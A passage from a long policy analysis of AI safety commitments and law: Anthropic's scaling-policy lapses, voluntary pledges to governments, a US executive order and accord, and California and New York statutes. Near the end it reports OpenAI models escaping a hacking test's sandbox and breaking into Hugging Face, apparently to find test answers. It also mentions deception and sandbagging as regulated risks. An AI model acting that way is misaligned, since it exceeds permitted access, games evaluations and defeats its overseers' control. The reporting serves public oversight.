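For other reports, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer only have to inform the board and the trust promptly after deciding. Under version 2.2, when the two officers approved new safeguards for a more capable model, they had to share their decision with both bodies first, so the directors could at least have objected before the company went ahead.

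Anthropic staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation and to update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. In February 2026, it also gave employees an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation. This should help an engineer who notices a gap in the monitoring but is not sure enough to accuse anyone.

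Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to release information periodically about internal reports of possible breaches. Under version 3.4, it says only that it "may" give public notice of a breach, and only if it has substantiated the report and found a material safety risk. But it also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. An employee who disagreed with the result of an investigation could therefore criticise the company's safety publicly, but might not be free to reveal its secrets.

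About once a year, Anthropic also hires a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could find that a risk report came out late or that the wrong person approved it. But the review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so Anthropic would pass if a report was on time and properly approved but wrongly concluded that a model was safe. Anthropic does not promise in the policy to publish the findings.

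### The lapses of 2024

Anthropic showed in October 2024 that a company can catch itself. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks it used to test for autonomy without updating the policy, which the policy could be read as requiring.
- It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some of its tests.
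- In one field, it had not designed its tests to give warning while a model was still well short of a threshold. The policy called for a sixfold margin.

The three days are minor, but leaving out the techniques could make a dangerous model look safe. One of them, "best-of-N", gives the model several attempts and counts the best. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. A tester who allowed only one attempt would usually see it fail, while an attacker could get the answer by trying repeatedly. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

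Nobody outside the company could easily have discovered these gaps, so the admission is evidence of good faith. It also shows the consequences of a breach. Anthropic changed the rule in three of the four cases: it extended the deadline to six months, clarified the wording on autonomy tests, and rewrote the policy to reflect that it could not reliably predict the sixfold margin. In the fourth case, the missing techniques, it started tracking the problem without loosening anything. Some of these changes were sensible, since rushed tests are often poor, but Anthropic could make them on its own, whereas a borrower who misses a payment cannot move the due date.

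Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk, but no independent party confirmed this. The public also can't tell how many lapses other companies have had, or whether Anthropic would have been as open about a more embarrassing one.

### When the law can step in

A voluntary statement can still have legal consequences. Some newer state laws penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework, and older, more general US law can also apply.

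| Area of law | Who can bring a case | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC); under similar state laws, state attorneys general and often customers | The company said or left out something likely to mislead reasonable customers, and it mattered to their choices |
| Securities fraud | Investors; the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has less to prove | The company misled investors about an important fact, knowingly or recklessly, and they relied on this and lost money as a result |
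| Contract | Someone to whom the company made a binding promise, or who reasonably relied on one | The company broke the promise, and the person suffered a loss |
| Negligence | People whom the company's conduct harmed | The company owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm |

Suppose a company states in a risk report that its filters check every conversation for weapons requests, but it has switched them off for one large customer because they slowed the service.

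The FTC would probably have the easiest case. The statement was false, and the agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that it caused harm. But it would have to show that the filters mattered to customers, and a business using the model for programming may not care about them. A company that had advertised its safety to win customers would find it harder to argue that the filters didn't matter. The agency might use evidence such as Dario Amodei's remark that responsible practices sometimes attract customers to Anthropic.

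The FTC has decades of experience with a similar kind of voluntary promise, the privacy policy. In 2004, it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rewrote its policy and rented out information it had already collected. Companies can generally change such promises for the future, but they take a legal risk if they apply the change to people who have already relied on the old one. Penalties for a first offence are often modest, usually an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

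Investors would have to prove more. They would have to show that someone at the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the deception caused their losses. Courts also tend to treat vague promises of good conduct as aspirations. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over the chief executive's violation of the company's published ethics code, because the code set out aspirations rather than facts that could be false. By the same reasoning, "we take catastrophic risk seriously" would be nearly impossible to sue over, while "our filters check every conversation" would be much easier. If the false statement is in the offering documents for a public share sale, however, people who buy shares in that offering generally don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. This now matters for Anthropic,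 which has filed such documents.

A contract claim would usually fail, because a company that publishes a policy is not normally making a deal with its readers. A customer could ask to have the policy written into its contract. Without such a term, someone who took a job or turned down another supplier because of the policy might argue that the company should be held to it. Courts sometimes enforce a promise that a person reasonably relied on, but reasonable reliance is hard to show when the company calls its policy "living" and openly reserves the right to change it.

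Negligence law would matter most after a disaster. If someone used the unfiltered account to make a weapon, the victims could cite the risk report as evidence that the company knew of the danger and regarded filters as a reasonable precaution. Courts generally treat a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but they don't treat every breach of those rules as negligent. The victims would also have to show that the filters would probably have stopped the attack, and that the company should be liable for someone else's crime. The claim could well fail if the attacker could have got the same help from another company's model.

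All of these claims are easier to bring over a false statement about the present than over a plan that the company later changed. Anthropic's old pledge to pause was about the future, and the company publicly withdrew it before having to act on it. A risk report contains many statements about what the company is doing now. Anthropic has dropped some of its promises and relies more on these reports, so it publishes more statements that a regulator could prove false.

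It is uncertain how courts would apply these rules to a scaling policy. But the FTC, unlike journalists or invited reviewers, can compel a company to hand over internal records even before a case begins. It could then compare what the company told the public about its safeguards with what the company's staff wrote at the time.

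## Promises made to governments

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because the pledge was part of its own policy, which its board can rewrite. A company that makes the same promise to a government can't change the text on its own. The government usually publishes the promise and can raise it at the next meeting. The company can still abandon the promise, but the officials it made the promise to may also regulate it, buy from it or decide whether it can export its models.

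Companies' promises to governments rarely give anyone a right to sue. They also depend on the government's continued interest, and a new president may not care about a predecessor's agreements.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, two months before Anthropic's first scaling policy took effect, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House (2024) announced the last addition, Apple, the following July.

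The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders probe their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish a report on each significant new model they released. The reports would cover the model's capabilities and limitations and the safety tests the company had run. Other commitments included labelling AI-generated images.

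The commitments contained no capability thresholds. Companies had to test for dangerous abilities, but they did not have to decide in advance which results would concern them or how they would respond. The promise to report covered only public releases, not models used internally. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on much the same issues came into force.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score the sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%.

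The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. The researchers could score only public evidence, and a company has good reason not to publish details of its defences, so a zero does not prove that its security was poor. But a company could name the security standard it follows, or the firm that tests its defences, without helping a thief much.

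The overall average is a poor guide to frontier developers. Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce also signed, and the public would learn little about the most dangerous capabilities even if all three reported perfectly.

A low score hurt a company's reputation slightly at most. University researchers assigned the scores two years after companies made the first promises, when the president who had obtained those promises was out of office.

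### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The commitments companies made at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 come much closer to a scaling policy. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and to monitor how close its models were to those thresholds. It also promised to explain how it had chosen the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

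The companies agreed to publish these frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to be open about how they carried them out. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They were still supposed to give more detail to trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

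This is fairly detailed for an international agreement, but each company still chooses its own thresholds and may base them on estimates of risk or the strength of its safeguards instead of capabilities. This helps explain why METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies it examined in December 2025.

Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a policy by around the time of the French summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's policy was a draft, which it replaced in August 2025. Magic and Nvidia signed the commitments later and also published policies. METR's December list did not include the other six original signatories, which were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The EU has since asked signatories of its code of practice for similar frameworks.

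The deadline probably did hasten publication, as several companies published within days of the summit. Companies that missed it faced no penalty.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. The companies had not agreed in Seoul on a deadline for publishing test results after a release, or on who would settle such disputes.

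Anthropic's case is harder to judge. It dropped the pledge to pause from its own policy in February 2026, but the Seoul commitments it signed still include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't keep below the threshold. Anthropic could argue that it decides which risks are intolerable, and that it may take competitors' behaviour into account when it does. The stronger promise therefore remains on the public record, but Anthropic has a lot of room to interpret it.

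### Executive Order 14409

In 2026, the US government focused on getting access to models before their release. In May, CGTN (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government evaluate new models early, under renegotiated Biden-era agreements. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which extended this arrangement to any developer with a sufficiently capable model.

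The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency would use this process to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether each model meets that threshold. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) adds that officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate.

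The US government thus has its own capability threshold, which does not use training computation as a stand-in for capability. But because the threshold is classified, the public can't tell whether it is stricter than, say, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be excellent at coaching novices through making a biological virus and still fall below it.

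A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered, give officials access for up to 30 days before release, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The partners could include operators of critical infrastructure, who would use the early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of the order set the 30-day period at 90 days.

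Participation is optional. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Formally, a developer could decline to take part and release its model immediately.

### A framework the public can't read

A White House official told Semafor that officials finished the AI model evaluation framework on time and presented it to companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it.

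Some of the contents reached the press anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A source familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even though officials are very worried about Chinese ones.

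Companies would reportedly submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees would have limited access. This would restrict internal use for up to a month, which is more than most proposals would do. But if employees had already been using the model for six months, most of the internal risk would have passed before the restriction began.

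People who agree on little else about AI objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and said the country can't regulate such important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to regulate frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public. Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

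In September, 28 organisations asked the president to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatories ranging from the progressive consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that Congress needs to see the framework while considering legislation.

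The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which techniques worry the NSA most. These reasons apply much less to the definition of a covered model or to the rules for choosing trusted partners. OpenAI publishes its definition of Critical cyber capability without publishing every test it uses, and the government could do the same.

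Suppose a developer submits a model, and officials find that it meets the classified threshold and that its filters have a serious flaw. The developer spends three weeks fixing it and then launches the model. Officials have learned all four things a company can disclose about a threshold: the definition, the test results, whether the model met the threshold, and the safeguards. The public has seen only a product launch, which would have looked the same if the model had fallen below the threshold or if the developer had never submitted it.

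The government can therefore learn far more about dangerous capabilities while the public learns nothing new. This makes the model in this example safer, which is an important benefit. But journalists and independent researchers can't check whether officials tested the model competently or treated its developer the same as a rival.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

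The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways.
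2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

None of the four layers includes a capability threshold. The companies agreed to monitor for biological dangers, but they did not agree on how much help with a weapon would be too much or what they would do at that point. This makes the accord less specific than the Seoul commitments, which required each company to choose thresholds and explain them.

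The auditor's task is also narrow. The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), has the auditor assess whether controls are "operating as intended". If a company designed a filter to stop half of all weapons requests, and it did, the auditor could truthfully report that it was operating as intended. The accord does not supply the standard an auditor would need to judge whether the controls were good enough.

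Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do this work, but the question is fair because the third layer calls for an "independent" auditor without defining independence. Anthropic's policy is much more precise about reviewers' financial and personal ties.

The auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's board. The four layers do not require the company to publish the findings or send them to the government. A company could therefore keep this promise in full without the government learning anything about its models.

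On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. The last column of the table below shows what an outsider could check.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
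| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who the auditor is, if the company names it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to get an independent committee of the board to meet and check that the company is complying | Whether the company says the committee met |

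The December list names SpaceX where the September list named xAI. The dates make it easier to embarrass companies into keeping to the accord, because if five have announced an auditor by New Year's Day, people will notice that the sixth has not. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December, receive its first report two years later and still have met its own deadline.

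The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord sets no date or condition for doing so.

### Voluntary in name only?

So far, a company that breaks one of these promises seems to risk little more than bad publicity. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that companies are under more pressure than this suggests, because early government review has become a licensing system that is voluntary in name only.

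Its main evidence is a series of events in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. Sam Altman called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

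The evidence about OpenAI is strong, since the company itself said it changed a launch at the government's request. The evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic is weaker. The centre describes the export controls as part of a pattern of punishing companies that don't comply, but it doesn't identify a request about Mythos or Fable that Anthropic had refused. It also concedes that the action may have been legitimate. The controls can't have been a penalty for declining to join the voluntary framework, because the framework did not yet exist.

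However, OpenAI did not need to know the government's motive. It had just seen a competitor lose access to the market, and a two-week delay would have seemed minor by comparison. People other than the president's usual opponents are also concerned about this kind of pressure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

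TechTarget questions whether early access will be voluntary in practice for companies that hold or are bidding for federal contracts. A company hoping to win a billion dollars of government work would find it much harder to refuse a 30-day review than one that sells only to consumers.

"Voluntary in name only" is therefore a reasonable description of early government access to the most capable closed models from US companies, but it fits the other promises much less well. Several companies missed the Seoul deadline without any visible penalty, and it is too early to know whether officials would punish a company for failing to hire an auditor under the accord.

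This leverage is also a poor substitute for a penalty written into law. A company that breaks a disclosure law knows what it failed to publish and can contest the fine in court. Under informal pressure, the consequences depend on whether officials are displeased. They could impose export controls on a company that had published every test result, and might do nothing to one that had published a misleading system card. In the summer's cases, the government used its leverage to delay launches and improve security, but not to make the companies tell the public more about their thresholds.

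Microsoft has a pre-release testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes replacing the informal arrangement with mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, "under the rule of law". This would make it clearer what officials can demand and when companies can refuse. The public would still learn the results only if the law also required someone to publish them.

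## State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's attorney general can sue a large AI developer that breaks its own safety policy, and New York will have a similar law from January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a policy and follow it, but each company sets its own capability thresholds. Two proposals in Congress would add outside checks on those decisions and override much of both state laws.

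### What SB 53 requires

California's governor signed *SB 53* on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with less revenue that trained an equally powerful model with investors' money would have to publish a short description of the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety policy.

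A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. One is how it defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and assesses whether a model has reached them. Others include safeguards, security for unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to in certain ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

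The legislature did not specify how much help with a weapon is too much. One company could set its threshold at coaching a novice through a known method and another at designing a new pandemic agent, and both would comply. A company could probably also comply with a fairly vague threshold, because the law requires it to describe its approach but sets no standard of precision.

The law adds a duty to follow the framework. If a company commits in its framework to testing a model's filters before release and then skips the tests, it has broken the law as well as its own policy. The company can still change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. An announcement like Anthropic's in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause, would satisfy that rule.

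Enforcement also depends on which document counts as the framework. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, so the state may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

A developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. Large developers already published much of this in system cards. For models that stay inside the company, a large developer instead sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records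 request.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

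SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The law bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years.

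Staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents get legal protection if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. A large developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform its officers and directors every quarter. An engineer who works on billing and sees a falsified test result would not qualify for these protections, though California's general whistleblower law might protect them.

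Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under the act, and only against a large developer. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation.

### What New York took out of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a much tougher bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That version would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March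 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the original covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing, while the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. As in California, large developers have to publish a framework and follow it, report on new models, and send officials summaries of the risks from internal use, but they choose their own thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so it also applies to a San Francisco company with New York customers.

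Lawmakers kept the original 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident. When Hochul signed the act in December, her office said the new maximum fines were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has no equivalent of California's protections for staff, but it gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The department might use that power to ask for more detailed frameworks.

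Removing the ban on unreasonably risky releases matters more than lowering the fines. Suppose a company's model can coach novices through making a virus, and its framework allows release with weak filters. Under the original act, the attorney general could have argued that the release was illegal even though the framework allowed it. Under the final version, the company complies if it follows its framework and describes the risk honestly.

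### A model meets its developer's biological threshold

Suppose a company with revenue well above $500 million has an unreleased model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On 1 February 2027, it determines that the model meets the company's own threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. It sent both states a summary of internal risks on 15 January and will send the next on 15 April.

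| What happens | Who must hear about it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company determines that the model meets the threshold | Nobody | None |
| It assesses the catastrophic risk from its own staff using the model | California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's Department of Financial Services | The next summary, on 15 April |
| The model helps someone carry out an attack that injures more than 50 people | The same two offices | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
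| The company releases the model | The public | The day of release |

The threshold determination is not an incident under either law, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. Officials would therefore first hear about it 73 days later, if at all. The summary has to cover risks from internal use, and the company might reasonably argue that its biological tests fall outside that requirement because they concern what outsiders could do with the model after release. If the company never releases the model, it would not have to tell the public about the determination.

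The company's framework may still require it to act. If the framework commits the company to stronger security as soon as a model meets the threshold, the company must provide that security or break the law. But an outsider who doesn't know the company has determined that a model meets the threshold can't tell that the commitment now applies. In California, a member of the safety team who saw the company ignore the commitment could report it to the attorney general.

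If thieves copied the weights in March, California would not require a report until the theft led to death or injury. This is probably the worst gap in the example, because the state could warn laboratories that sell DNA to watch for suspicious orders only if it knew about the theft.

A company faces no fine for staying silent where the law does not require disclosure. If the company skipped its April summary, it would face a fine of up to $1 million in each state. If it sent no summaries for a year, and each state counted four violations, the maximum would be $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that combined $14 million about every six hours. Even for a company that only just qualifies as large, a single $1 million fine is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue.

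The company would take a greater legal risk by lying than by staying silent. If it falsely told journalists in March that none of its models had reached its biological threshold, it would probably violate California's ban on false statements, even though it had no duty to tell them anything.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework and therefore the law. According to the group, the framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research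 or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

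The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. So even if the court accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, it might still have to decide whether the newer model was autonomous.

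SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might cover OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but it doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework. A court that read the framework as the Midas Project did could find a violation even if OpenAI sincerely read it differently. However, the dispute gives companies a reason to write frameworks that are open to interpretation.

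The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No official action over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

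### California sues OpenAI

The state did take OpenAI to court later that year, over a different matter. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the escape. Nobody had died or been injured, the damage was not catastrophic, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The last reason is debatable because the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. Even if the exclusion did not apply, a regulator would have had to show that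 the models deceived OpenAI to get out and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He announced a lawsuit on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the lawsuit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators.

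The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

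No court has ruled on these allegations, but the case fits the pattern that a false statement about present safeguards is easier to challenge than a change of plan. The older laws also offer more powerful remedies than SB 53. Under them, a court can order a company to change how it tests its models. The unfair competition law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled. Counted that way, misleading 400 people could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, and misleading a million people could bring one of up to $2.5 billion.

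No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because the state can't easily find a violation involving an unreleased model and a confidential summary.

### Two federal proposals

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has put forward two federal texts, both still proposals. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June, also names Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as a sponsor. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, covers only the most advanced models.

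| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Outside review | A licensed organisation checks compliance and adequacy every six months | An auditor checks compliance every year; for the very largest developers, a licensed organisation also checks adequacy at least every six months |
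| What the public sees of the review | Summaries that combine findings from many reviews | A redacted copy of each report within 30 days |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for staff | Employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law | None |
| Override of state law | Expires after three years | No expiry date |

Both use SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise that figure by regulation but not lower it. They are more likely to need to lower it, because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with, say, 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

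Each text would require developers to publish a framework that identifies the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer", much as California does, but would also let officials set a minimum. The June draft would let the Commerce Department write rules on thresholds and how companies assess risk. The FRONTIER Act goes further and would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including the part on thresholds. A measurable minimum for help with biological weapons would limit the thresholds companies could choose, but little would change if the rules only required companies to explain their thresholds clearly.

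Both proposals would require developers to report more incidents than California does. Stolen weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach. But the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has happened. A company that wasn't watching its models could learn of an escape days late and still meet the deadline.

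### Independent verification

The FRONTIER Act would require the strictest reviews for the largest developers, defined as those that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary. The reviewers would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and their work would also cover models that the company uses only internally. They would send their report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company couldn't withhold it while negotiating the wording.

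In the earlier example, this would change who learns about the unreleased biological model. The company would still have no duty to announce its determination on 1 February. But if reviewers examined the model and delivered their report on 30 June, the company would have to publish a redacted copy by 30 July, even if it had not released the model. The redactions might remove the important part. The Under Secretary could review whether they were justified, but the bill is unclear about what would happen if they weren't.

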